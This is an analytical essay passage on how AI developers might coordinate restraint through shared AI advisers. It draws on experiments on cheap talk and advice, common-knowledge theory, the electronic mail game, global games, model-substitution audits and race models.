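Aumann objected in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that a developer planning to proceed would promise restraint just as readily as one planning to restrain. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, describes a reply by the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin. They accept the logic but point out that if developer A thought its rival B believed the promise, A would want to keep it, because restraining would earn A 9 and proceeding only 8. The promise gives A a reason to restrain, though it doesn't prove that A will. Farrell had also suggested that Aumann's objection is compelling if A decides what to do before speaking, but that if A speaks first, it may reason that B probably believes the promise and that restraint is now its own best choice. Both views are internally consistent, and which one describes real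 behavior depends on what people believe about one another.

Charness tested both views with students in Barcelona. In each round, one player in a pair sent the other a note saying which action the sender intended to take. The risky joint action paid 90 points to each player if both took it, and a player who took it alone got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. The harshest version had the same 7/8 threshold as the stag hunt here. Without notes, pairs reached the good joint outcome 16 percent of the time. When the sender wrote the note before choosing an action, they reached it 86 percent of the time, and the rate barely changed with the size of the risk. When the sender chose first, the rate averaged 38 percent, but two of the six groups cooperated almost throughout and two others soon stopped.

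These results are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Aumann's argument, and they contrast with those of Clark and colleagues, whose players mostly failed to carry out their joint announcements. When Charness repeated his experiment with Clark and colleagues' payoffs, pairs still reached the good outcome 84 percent of the time. Only one person in each of his pairs made an announcement, whereas both did in Clark and colleagues' experiment. That difference cannot be a general explanation, because an earlier experiment by Cooper and colleagues found two-way announcements more effective than one-way ones in a game where nobody had a reason to mislead. Written notes may also feel more binding than messages on a screen, but in a prisoner's dilemma, Charness's senders promised on paper to cooperate 79 percent of the time and kept the promise only about a tenth of the time.

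An adviser that is not a player has no action of its own to hide, so Aumann's reason for distrusting a promise does not apply to its advice. But the advice is not direct evidence of what the rival will do, because the rival may ignore it. Aumann's objection also still applies in two cases. A developer's announcement that it will follow the adviser is itself a promise, which a developer planning to proceed would be just as happy to make. And if the adviser benefits from restraint, or belongs to a company that does, it would recommend restraint whatever it expected the developers to do.

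Kuang, Weber and Dana (2007), in *How effective is advice from interested parties?*, measured how much an adviser's stake matters. Two players each chose a, b or c and earned money only if they matched. Each earned 6 points for matching on a, 5 for b and 4 for c. A third person made no choice but received 5 points if both players chose b. Without advice, 61 percent of players chose b, presumably out of consideration for the third person. When the third person recommended b, 63 percent chose it. When the same recommendation came from a student with no stake in the game, 81 percent did. About a third of pairs matched on b in the first two conditions, and three quarters did with the neutral adviser. The groups had only 18 to 32 players each, but the pattern fits Aumann's reasoning well, since players seem to have ignored a recommendation that the adviser would have made in any case.

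An AI adviser would often come from an AI company, perhaps one of the rivals. If the other company suspects that the model favors its maker, a public recommendation of restraint may have as little effect as the third person's advice did.

### How people respond to public recommendations

Many people follow advice from a neutral source, even toward an outcome that is worse for all of them. Kuang and colleagues report that *Credible assignments in coordination games* (van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio, 1992) used a similar game of matching choices and recommended an outcome that paid both players less than another available one. Forty-eight percent of players followed the recommendation. In a different game, *Equilibrium selection in experimental games with recommended play* (Brandts and Macleod, 1995) found that 31 percent did. In Kuang and colleagues' own version, without a third person, nobody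 chose b until the experimenter recommended it, and then half the players did. A public message can apparently create expectations that the payoffs alone would not, but only some people follow it when it recommends an inferior outcome. Pairs then often mismatch, which leaves them worse off than either equilibrium would.

People follow advice more readily when it agrees with their interests. Kuang and colleagues recruited six outsiders, two of whom recommended a, the best outcome for both players. In the sessions that used those two outsiders' advice, 95 percent of players chose a, compared with 39 percent of those who played the same game without advice. The 95 percent is above the 7/8 that the stag hunt requires, but the task was easier. Players who failed to match got nothing whichever action they chose, so following the advice was no riskier than ignoring it. In a stag hunt, a developer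 that follows the advice gets 0 if the other ignores it, while a developer that ignores it gets at least 7. Brandts and Macleod found that payoffs outside the recommended outcome influence what people do, so this difference should matter.

In *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game*, Chaudhuri, Zhou and colleagues (2006) tested a recommendation in an actual stag hunt. Most players failed to reach the better outcome without a recommendation, but most reached it every time when the experimenters recommended it. Together with Charness's results, this is good evidence that one public message can be enough to coordinate people when everyone prefers joint restraint and the source has no stake in the outcome. Both experiments used students and small sums, though, and a company that showed restraint alone might lose far more than a student who missed a prize.

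### Copies of one language model

Two companies that consult the same AI model may receive the same message without anyone publishing it. Ballestero and colleagues measured how often this would happen and whether copies of a model can avoid it when they need to. They asked 16 language models and 301 people to answer 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a color. One version of the task only required a valid answer, a second rewarded matching another participant's answer, and a third rewarded giving a different one. The models answered each question 50 times in each version, with no memory of their other answers.

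| Task | People | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The figures show how often two participants gave the same answer. When matching was rewarded, copies of one model matched more than twice as often as people did. The models also adjusted to the task, so their agreement was not just habit. They answered "1" about 6 percent of the time when any positive number would do, but 79 percent of the time when matching was rewarded. When differing was rewarded, the copies still gave the same answer in more than a quarter of cases, nearly seven times as often as people did.

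The copies understood the task, and their written reasoning usually mentioned the need for an obscure answer, but copies that reason alike tend to arrive at the same one. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy reduced collisions by only about two percentage points. Giving the copies different personas, based on the human participants, helped somewhat, but they still did much worse than people. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, reduced collisions but made the models worse at matching. The most effective change was to have each model list 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, which brought collisions between copies down to 12 percent.

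Copies of DeepSeek-R1 collided 11 percent of the time when they would have done better by differing, while copies of Gemma 3 did so 93 percent of the time. All the main data date from November 2025, and newer models may be better at differing. But greater capability would not remove the problem, because two identical copies with the same information and no randomness cannot give different answers.

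This tendency to agree helps in a stag hunt. Two companies that consult copies of one model are likely to get the same recommendation, which they need for joint restraint. But the copies can also agree on recommending against restraint, which would lead the companies to the worse equilibrium.

In chicken, the adviser must be able to tell one developer to yield while the other proceeds. Ballestero and colleagues' task was in one way easier, because the models could avoid matching by choosing among thousands of cities, while chicken offers only two actions. If both copies recommend restraint, each developer will proceed, because it can guess that the other received the same advice. If both recommend proceeding, the result is the joint rush. Randomness helps, but copies that randomize separately can do no better than the developers could on their own. The copies also need a shared random draw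 and a label that distinguishes the two companies, such as a name or a role. The best outcome the developers would have reason to accept depends on which of these the copies have.

| What the copies have | Payoffs | Both restrain | Both proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither labels nor randomness | No stable advice | – | – |
| Separate randomness | 5.4 each | 36% | 16% |
| Labels | 9 and 3 | 0% | 0% |
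| Labels and a public draw | 6 each | 0% | 0% |
| Labels and a secret draw | 6 3/7 each | 43% | 0% |

These limits apply to developers that follow the advice whenever doing so is in their interest. But Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) note in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, in practice, neither people nor AI systems satisfy every obedience constraint.

Labels alone would allow a simple rule, for example that the company whose name comes first in the alphabet proceeds. This prevents a joint rush, but the company that always yields has a strong reason to look for another adviser. Adding a public draw, such as the last digit of a lottery result, makes the rule fair over time. Copies would also have to settle on the same rule, which is the kind of matching problem they are good at. Ballestero and colleagues gave their models no labels, so their experiment does not show how well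 copies would do this. The adviser's operator could avoid the guesswork by writing the rule into the model's instructions, provided both companies accept it before they know which will have to yield.

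## What rivals must know about each other's adviser

Writing a rule into the model's instructions helps only if each company knows that the other's model follows it too. A company that is told "restrain" has to work out what its rival was told and how the rival will respond. That depends on whether the rival consults the adviser at all, whether it uses the same version, whether both companies know what rule that version follows, and whether the rival takes the advice seriously.

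Small doubts about these four conditions add up. In the stag hunt, a developer should restrain only if it is at least 87.5 percent sure that its rival will too. Suppose the rival will restrain only if all four conditions hold, and that the conditions are independent. A developer that is 96 percent sure of each condition is then only 85 percent sure that its rival will restrain, so it should proceed. To restrain, it would need to be almost 97 percent sure of each.

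The rival is making the same calculation. If developer B suspects that developer A has stopped using the adviser, B will proceed. If A thinks B has this suspicion, A should proceed too, even if the suspicion is false. A therefore has to consider what B believes about A, what B believes A believes about B, and so on. Common knowledge of all four conditions would remove all these doubts.

### Common knowledge and "everyone knows"

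According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in his 1969 book *Convention*, and Aumann independently gave another definition in 1976. Under both definitions, a fact that everyone knows is not necessarily common knowledge. Suppose a supplier privately tells each of two companies that the other has bought the adviser. Both companies now know that both have it, but neither knows that the other knows. One may therefore worry that the other still expects it to act without advice.

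Psychologists call this shared knowledge, and it has levels. At the first level, everyone knows the fact, and at the second, everyone also knows that everyone knows it. Common knowledge requires all of the infinitely many levels, which seems impossible for a finite mind.

Aumann's definition of common knowledge avoids the endless list of what each company knows about the other's knowledge. An event is self-evident if it cannot happen without everyone knowing it has happened. A fact is common knowledge if a self-evident event that implies it has occurred. An announcement to both companies in one room is close to self-evident, because each can see that the other is listening. If the companies get separate e-mails instead, either e-mail could arrive without the other company knowing, so its arrival is not self-evident.

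### Why confirmations are never enough

If messages can get lost, they cannot create common knowledge. The standard illustration is the coordinated attack problem, which *Common knowledge revisited* traces to work by Gray in 1978. Generals A and B command two divisions on hills above an enemy camp. In the version in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996), A learns whether the enemy is unprepared. The generals win if both attack an unprepared enemy at dawn. They lose if the enemy is ready or if only one of them attacks. They can communicate only by messenger, who may get lost or captured.

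Suppose neither general will risk attacking alone. B cannot attack without a message from A, because the enemy may be ready. A therefore cannot attack until he receives B's confirmation. B knows this, so he cannot attack until he learns that his confirmation arrived, which takes another messenger.

No number of messengers solves the problem. Suppose n is the smallest number of delivered messages that makes an attack safe. The general who sent the last one does not know whether it arrived. For all he knows, only n − 1 got through, which is too few, so he stays in camp. The other general would then attack alone, so n messages are not enough.

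The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved a general version in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*. Under any procedure that never sends one general to attack alone, the generals attack only when the attack is common knowledge. Halpern and Moses also proved that when delivery is not guaranteed, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without them.

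Few rivals insist on certainty, though, and Morris and Shin point out that the paradox disappears if the generals follow orders and can tolerate a small risk. General A is ordered to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, and General B to attack if he receives one message, so they fail to coordinate only when that messenger gets lost. The problem returns when each general decides for himself at the last moment, as two competing developers would.

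### The electronic mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein described that harder case in 1989, with computers in place of messengers. His argument also applies to the two developers. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the step is safe, in which case each developer does better by proceeding whatever the other does. Otherwise the step is dangerous and the developers are in the stag hunt. Only A learns whether the step is safe. If it is dangerous, A's computer sends B a message, B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1 percent chance of being lost.

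- If B receives nothing, either the step is safe (probability 0.1) or A's first message got lost (0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009). B is therefore about 92 percent sure that the step is safe and that A will proceed. B proceeds.
- If A sends a warning but gets no confirmation, either the warning got lost (0.01) or the confirmation did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). A lost warning is slightly more likely, at 50.3 percent, and in that case B proceeds. A is less than half sure that B will restrain, far short of 7/8, so A proceeds.
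- If B receives the warning but no reply to its confirmation, B is in the same position. Its confirmation probably got lost, which would leave A without one, and A would then proceed. B proceeds.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. After a thousand confirmations, each developer knows that the step is dangerous, knows that the other knows it, and so on for hundreds of levels. Yet both still proceed, even though both would prefer joint restraint. A more reliable network does not help, because as the chance of losing a message shrinks, the chance that a missing reply means the developer's own message was lost, rather than the reply, approaches one half but never falls below it.

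Morris and Shin's remedy is for A to send one warning that B's computer does not confirm. A can then restrain whenever it sends the warning, and B can restrain whenever it receives one. When A sends the warning, it is 99 percent sure that B will restrain, and when B receives it, B is certain that A will. With the payoffs here, this works as long as the message gets lost no more than one time in eight. Restraint is now possible but not guaranteed, because it is still an equilibrium for both developers to proceed regardless of the message.

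Delays can prevent coordination just as lost messages can. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, every message arrives, either at once or after a short delay, and the generals have no synchronized clocks. A doesn't know when B received the message, so A waits until B must have started. B doesn't know when A sent it, so B waits until A must have started. Each waits for the other, so neither ever attacks. Companies reading an adviser's report at different times could get stuck the same way, but they share a calendar, so the report can set a start date for restraint.

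### Common p-belief

The one-message system works because it produces common p-belief, a weaker form of common knowledge that Monderer and Samet introduced in 1989. For a fact to be common p-belief, each person must give it a probability of p or more, must be at least that confident that all the others do the same, and so on at every further level.

Common p-belief can also be defined without an endless list. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief when a p-evident event has occurred that makes everyone believe the fact with probability at least p. *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, a set of lecture slides (Oyama, 2015), connects this to games. Suppose each player has an action that is their best choice whenever they believe with probability at least p that the others will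 take their corresponding actions. Then there is an equilibrium in which everyone takes those actions whenever the payoffs are common p-belief. For the stag hunt, p is 7/8.

In the one-message system, the danger becomes common 99-percent belief as soon as the warning arrives, but with automatic confirmations it never becomes even common 50-percent belief, however many messages get through.

Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, shows that extra information can therefore do harm. Two people who know only that something is 99 percent likely have common 99-percent belief in it. If each then receives private information like that in the automatic confirmations, the common belief collapses, although the thing itself is as likely as before. Companies that want to reassure each other may do better with one announcement than with a long series of private messages about who has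 read what.

All this would matter less if the payoffs were different. Suppose a developer that proceeds alone gets 0 instead of 8, perhaps because it faces heavy liability, which an adviser cannot impose itself. Restraint is then the better choice once the developer is at least 7/16 sure that its rival will also hold back. For thresholds below one half, like this one, a result by Kajii and Morris, reported by Morris and Shin, guarantees a good deal of common belief under any communication system, provided the players share a common prior. If the developers are 98 percent likely to be in this modified game, that fact is common 7/16-belief at least 91 percent of the time.

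### When each side's copy is imperfect

An adviser can also fail by giving the two developers different messages. Suppose it draws "restrain" or "proceed" with equal odds, and each developer's copy independently reverses the message with probability e. A reversal might come from a differently worded question or an altered model.

A developer that hears "restrain" can be 1 − e sure that this was the original message. If it was, the rival also heard "restrain" with probability 1 − e. If it was not, the rival heard "restrain" only by mistake, with probability e. The chance that the rival heard the same thing is therefore

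(1 − e)² + e².

A developer told to restrain will obey only if this probability is at least 7/8, which requires e to be below about 6.7 percent. At an error rate of 5 percent, the developer is 90.5 percent sure that its rival will restrain, so it obeys, but at 10 percent it is only 82 percent sure, so it proceeds. Obeying "proceed" is always worthwhile here, because it requires only that the rival not be very likely to restrain.

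The limit depends on how often the adviser recommends restraint. If it does so only one time in ten, a "restrain" message is more likely to be a mistake, and e must stay below about 1.4 percent. If it does so nine times in ten, e can be as high as about 11.4 percent. The copies of an adviser that recommends restraint only in emergencies must therefore be much more reliable than the copies of one that recommends it most of the time.

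These errors do much less damage than those in the electronic mail game, because the doubt does not grow from one level to the next. With a 5 percent error rate, a developer that hears "restrain" is 90.5 percent sure that its rival heard it too, and a rival that heard it is equally sure. "Both heard restrain" is therefore a 90.5-percent-evident event, which is enough. In Rubinstein's game, a developer waiting for a reply thinks its rival is more likely than not to be one message behind. B is certain to proceed if it receives no warning, so each developer in turn concludes that it should proceed too, however many messages it has received. With garbled copies, a developer that hears "restrain" sees only a 9.5 percent chance that its rival will proceed, which is too small to start the same chain of reasoning.

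When errors make the two copies disagree, one developer still restrains alone and gets 0. With a 5 percent error rate, this happens 9.5 percent of the time.

### Private estimates of the danger

So far only the messages have been uncertain, but companies' own measurements can be uncertain too. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, studied what they called global games, in which each player observes the payoffs with a small private error. They proved that in games with two players and two actions, as the errors shrink toward zero, the players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium where both players take the action that is better for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to take either one. In the stag hunt, such a player expects 4.5 from restraining and 7.5 from proceeding, so small private errors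 lead both players to proceed.

To see why, let x measure the danger, and suppose restraint is worth x more than proceeding if the rival restrains and 1 − x less if the rival proceeds. The stag hunt, with its payoffs divided by 8, has x = 1/8. Whatever its rival does, a developer should proceed if x is below 0 and restrain if x is above 1.

Each developer measures x with a tiny error and proceeds if its reading is below 0. A developer whose reading is just above 0 thinks there is about an even chance that its rival's reading is lower, in which case the rival will almost certainly proceed. With even odds, restraint gains x/2 and loses (1 − x)/2, a net change of x − 1/2. This is negative, so the developer proceeds too. The same reasoning then applies to slightly higher readings, until x reaches 1/2. The opposite argument, working down from readings above 1, shows that developers choose restraint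 at every reading above 1/2. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the same cutoff.

A stag hunt with x = 1/8 is well below the threshold. If measurement errors never exceed 0.001, two developers that both read 0.125 know that restraint would be better for both, each knows that the other knows this, and so on for about sixty levels. They proceed anyway, because at some deeper level one of them must allow for a reading below zero.

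A public estimate can break this chain. If both companies see a precise published figure for x, each expects the other's private reading to be close to it. A developer whose own reading is slightly low then expects its rival's to be higher, rather than equally likely to be higher or lower. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) notes that public information can act as a coordination device and make several equilibria possible again, depending on how precise it is compared with private information. A shared risk assessment could therefore make restraint possible where private measurement had ruled it out, but not certain, since the joint rush would still be an equilibrium.

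Better private measurement can work against this. A company with a strong evaluation team will give more weight to its own reading and less to the published one, which brings back the reasoning that leads to a rush. It is hard to judge how much this matters in practice. Morris and Shin raise the problem that nobody may know what the noisy signals in these models correspond to in real life.

Advice about how much to slow down is more fragile than advice about whether to stop. Morris and Shin's 1996 paper considers players who choose from a continuous range, want to match each other, and should ideally adjust to changing conditions. Even when those conditions are common p-belief with p very close to 1, the only equilibrium can be one fixed choice that stays the same whatever the conditions. If two developers want to match each other's pace but rely on slightly different estimates of the danger,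 they could get stuck at one speed however great the danger is. Publishing a single recommended pace would avoid that.

### How people handle levels of knowledge

People do not reason through sixty levels, so they may coordinate where the theory predicts failure. Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, tested how much the levels matter. Participants played butchers and bakers who could each work alone for a smaller, certain profit or try to make hot dogs together for a larger one, which paid only if both chose it. In the private condition, a player knew that circumstances favored working together but not what the partner knew. In the shared conditions, a messenger gave players limited information about each other's knowledge. In the common-knowledge condition, a loudspeaker announced the circumstances to both.

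Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) quotes Thomas saying that about 15 percent of people chose to cooperate with private knowledge, about 50 percent with shared knowledge and 85 percent with common knowledge. The rate with private knowledge barely changed when the researchers varied the payoffs or the number of players. FORRT's *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* summarizes a 2019 replication by Peters and colleagues that found the same ranking but smaller differences.

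| What players knew | Chose to work together in the replication |
|---|---|
| Private knowledge | 39% |
| One level of shared knowledge | 43% |
| Two levels of shared knowledge | 55% |
| Common knowledge | 70% |

The replication kept 247 participants and excluded 345, so its exact rates are uncertain, but both experiments suggest that a public announcement leads to much more cooperation than private briefings do. Cooperation stayed below 7/8 in both experiments even with common knowledge, although the comparison is loose because their payoffs differed from those of the stag hunt here.

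People also tend to mistake shared knowledge for common knowledge. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) studied 802 people in a game about two colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart. Each knows only their own arrival time and chooses between the canteen and the office. Meeting in the canteen is slightly better than both going to the office, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to the office. If their choices differ, each player can lose up to $9.21 of a $10 bonus.

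Someone who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague who arrives at 9:00 and must go to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:40 may have a colleague who arrives at 8:50 and worries about this, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival time. Players can rule out a mismatch only if both always go to the office, which would have left each with $9.80 after ten rounds. The 680 people who played online for money kept an average of $2.36, and more than half lost everything. About 90 percent chose the canteen when they arrived at 8:40, and about half did when they arrived at 8:50. When one player arrived at 8:50, nearly half of the pairs failed to match. When asked what arrival time would make the canteen safe, fewer than 4 percent correctly answered that none would.

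This habit could help or hurt two developers. In the electronic mail game, two players who treated two or three confirmations as good enough would both hold back, and they would do better than strict reasoners. But they could disagree about how many confirmations are enough, and one would then hold back while the other didn't. The canteen game probably exaggerates that danger, because its players had no way to agree on a cutoff beforehand.

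Public events seem to produce common knowledge without this counting. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed 57 people animations of two security guards who both saw a student spill coffee. In one version the guards could see each other watching. In another, each watched from behind bookshelves, unaware of the other. The participants judged whether one guard could justifiably hold a belief with 18 layers of "she knows that I know". When the guards had watched together, 89.5 percent said he could, and when they had watched separately, 17.5 percent wrongly said the same.

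In a companion study with written stories, 63.3 percent agreed when the event was public and 23.3 percent when only one character knew about the other. The samples were small, but both studies suggest that people need to witness something together more than they need to reason about it. For two companies, this is a reason to announce the adviser, its version and its rule at a joint event rather than have each company learn the details separately.

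### Checking that both sides used the same model

An announcement can establish which model the companies have agreed to use, but they may still get different answers to the same question because language models usually generate text partly at random. Suppose a model answers "restrain" in 80 percent of runs on a borderline question, and each company asks once. A company that gets "restrain" should then be only 80 percent sure that its rival got it too, which is below 7/8. If the companies agreed to each run the question eleven times and follow the majority answer, that answer would be "restrain" almost 99 percent of the time.

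A shared adviser can coordinate restraint only if both rivals ask it the same question. A company will usually add its own documents and instructions, which its rival cannot see. Even an honest description of its own safety measures could change the answer. Agreeing on one published prompt would solve this, but each company would have to leave out whatever it wants to keep confidential.

The two companies may also get different models under the same name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines providers that advertise one model and serve another, deliberately or by accident. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, a model from a different family, a fine-tuned variant, or a quantized version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. A provider could also update a model without renaming it after one company has consulted it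 and before the other does.

A customer can test for substitution by sending many prompts and comparing the answers with those the advertised model should give. The comparison has to be statistical because the genuine model's answers vary too. A useful test should rarely accuse an honest provider and rarely miss a substitution. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that tests based only on a model's answers or style are often easy to defeat with realistic substitutions. Many stronger methods require inside access that customers of a hosted service don't have. The paper's method uses the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services display.

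Even an imperfect audit can affect whether rivals cooperate in a stag hunt. Suppose a company is 80 percent sure that its rival's copy is genuine, and an auditor uses a test that catches 80 percent of substitutions and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine models. If the rival's copy passes, the company can be 95 percent sure that it is genuine. The company would learn little about its rival's copy by testing its own, so the two would need an auditor that both trust, with access to both services. Each would also have to know that the other had seen the results.

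The companies could avoid the provider by running the same open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. They could compare cryptographic fingerprints of the files and agree on the prompt and the random settings. Each could then reproduce the other's answer almost exactly. That is useful in a stag hunt, but in a game of chicken it would reveal advice that the best correlation device needs to keep private.

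For a stag hunt, a joint session would be simpler still. Representatives of both companies could agree on a question, put it to the model once, and read the answer together. With only one answer, they would not need to compare versions, prompts or separate runs, and each would see the other receive it. But neither would learn whether the other intended to follow the answer, since a company that had already decided to proceed could also attend.

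## How a shared signal can release everyone at once

A joint session that can support restraint can also end it on both sides at once. The adviser's answer may do this by giving the companies new information about the danger. Even an answer with no new information may do it if each company expects the other to react.

### When the estimate of danger falls

The payoffs so far have included the danger of the step only implicitly. Adding a possible disaster to the prisoner's dilemma from the first table makes that danger explicit. If one or both developers proceed, both lose an amount L with probability r. If both restrain, each gets 2. A developer that proceeds alone gets 3 − rL on average, and its rival gets −rL. If both proceed, each gets 1 − rL.

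Let q be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraining yields 2q − (1 − q)rL, and proceeding yields 3q + (1 − q) − rL. The difference is qrL − 1, so restraint pays only if

q ≥ 1/(rL).

A developer that proceeds always gains 1. It also loses rL, but only if its rival restrains, because a rival that proceeds has already created the danger. If rL is below 1, proceeding is better even when the rival is certain to restrain, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If rL is above 1, the game is a stag hunt. When L is 20, the estimate of r has the following effect.

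| Estimated danger | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 4% | Restraint never pays |
| 5% | 100% |
| 6% | 83% |
| 8% | 63% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% |

Suppose a shared adviser revises its estimate from 6 to 4 percent. Two developers that trusted each other completely would now both proceed. Even a revision to 5.5 percent would raise the confidence each needs in the other to 91 percent, which could end restraint between developers that are only 85 percent sure of each other. Developers that share an adviser get such a revision at the same time, whereas separate teams of analysts would probably reach it at different times.

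The good news can leave both developers worse off. At 4 percent, the danger is too small to outweigh the temptation to proceed, so both abandon restraint and each gets 0.2 instead of the 2 they would each get if both restrained.

An adviser could sometimes prevent this by publishing less. Suppose the developers think the danger is equally likely to be 4 or 8 percent. Only the average affects their expected payoffs, and an average of 6 percent can sustain restraint. If the adviser publishes the exact figure, restraint becomes easier when the figure is 8 percent and impossible when it is 4 percent. Each developer then averages at most 1.1, compared with 2 if both had shown restraint without the news. But if the possible figures are 2 and 6 percent, the average of 4 percent rules out restraint, and publishing the exact figure makes it possible half the time.

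Bank depositors show a similar pattern in the laboratory. *Should regulators always be transparent?* (Chakravarty, Choo and colleagues, 2021) found that full disclosure of a bank's condition made runs less likely when the bank was insolvent on average and more likely when it was solvent on average. Disclosure helps when people would otherwise expect the worst, but it does harm when it removes uncertainty that was keeping them calm.

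The case for vagueness holds only if, at every level of danger, everyone is better off when all show restraint than when all rush. If the step were safe and useful, the same vagueness would hold back something everyone should want.

### Shared and independent mistakes

The adviser's estimate can also be wrong. Suppose a step is dangerous, and each of five actors has a 10 percent chance of misjudging it as safe and proceeding. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one proceeds is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵), which is the unilateralist's curse again. If all five rely on one adviser with the same 10 percent error rate, the chance that anyone proceeds falls to 10 percent, but all five proceed whenever the adviser is wrong.

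An average of 0.5 actors proceed in either case, so the two kinds of error are equally bad if the harm is proportional to the number that proceed. Otherwise, the comparison depends on how many actors must proceed to cause the harm.

| Harm begins when | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| At least one proceeds | 41% | 10% |
| At least two proceed | 8.1% | 10% |
| At least three proceed | 0.9% | 10% |
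| All five proceed | 0.001% | 10% |

Sharing an adviser is much safer if a single uncontrollable AI system would be a catastrophe for everyone. But if the worst outcome is every company rushing ahead at once, perhaps because the others could still contain one reckless company, independent judgment is safer. When everyone follows the same mistaken advice, there is also no one left who might notice the mistake and object.

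These figures assume that an actor restrains whenever it judges the step dangerous. In the danger model, it must also be confident enough that the others will restrain. With five actors, q is the probability that all four others restrain, which is at most 66 percent if their errors are independent. At a danger of 6 percent, restraint requires a q of 83 percent, so even the actors that judged correctly would proceed. A shared adviser solves that problem, because an actor that reads a warning knows that the others have read it too.

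The actors could also combine their judgments before anyone acts. If five advisers make independent errors 10 percent of the time and everyone follows the majority, the majority is wrong only 0.9 percent of the time. The actors would still agree, as they would with a shared adviser, but they would be wrong much less often. This requires the advisers' errors to be independent, and those of five AI models trained on similar data may not be. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, even different models often gave the same answer to open-ended questions.

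Real advisers' answers fall somewhere between fully independent and identical, and defining what makes their information more similar is surprisingly hard. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026), in *Similarity of Information in Games*, study this question because of the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, which some researchers and journalists linked to depositors reading the same posts on Twitter. Their first example shows that a higher correlation between signals can make a run smaller.

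Two depositors each receive a private signal that their bank is healthy, middling or weak. Someone with a healthy signal always stays, and someone with a weak signal always withdraws, so the size of the largest possible run depends on those with a middling signal. Suppose the signals become more correlated because one depositor less often sees "healthy" while the other sees "weak". Depositors with a healthy or weak signal now face someone with a middling signal more often. A depositor with a middling signal therefore faces another middling one less often and a healthy one more often. She becomes less sure that the other will run, so she may stay.

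Basak and colleagues instead measure similarity by how likely a person thinks it is, given her own signal, that another person received the same one. They prove that greater similarity widens the range of equilibria in a large class of coordination games, so the largest possible run gets larger and the smallest gets smaller. A planner who expects people to choose the worst equilibrium should therefore want their information to be less similar, and one who expects them to choose the best should want it to be more similar. In congestion games such as chicken, where people want to avoid doing what others do, greater similarity shrinks the set of equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy.

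An AI company that has just read "restrain" from its adviser therefore needs to know how often its rival reads "restrain" in that situation. The average agreement between the two advisers doesn't measure this, because two models could agree on most questions but differ on the borderline ones.

### Knowing who is ahead

Rivals may also ask an adviser how far ahead each of them is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this knowledge affects a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

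A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. When e = 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means capability matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
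| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this holds throughout their model. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. It sets safety at its lead divided by e, just low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by taking greater risks to catch up. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. When enmity is low and capability counts for little, as in the second column, it can be more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability than to know everyone's.

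In this very simple model, each team chooses once and nobody learns anything about how dangerous the technology is. The model also omits the main argument for publishing progress, that rivals otherwise cannot tell whether anyone is holding back. But it gives a reason to separate two services an adviser might provide, estimating the danger and ranking the teams. The data that Anthropic and OpenAI were disclosing by December 2026, on how fast their models were improving, are closer to a ranking. If the data show that the two companies are nearly level, each might have more reason to hurry.

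### Announcements that contain no news

A public signal can also end restraint even if it carries no information about the danger or the rivals. Economists call such a signal a sunspot. It has no effect on payoffs, but people respond to it because they expect others to respond. For example, players in a stag hunt can use a public coin toss to choose between the two equilibria, and they all abandon restraint whenever the toss lands on the joint rush.

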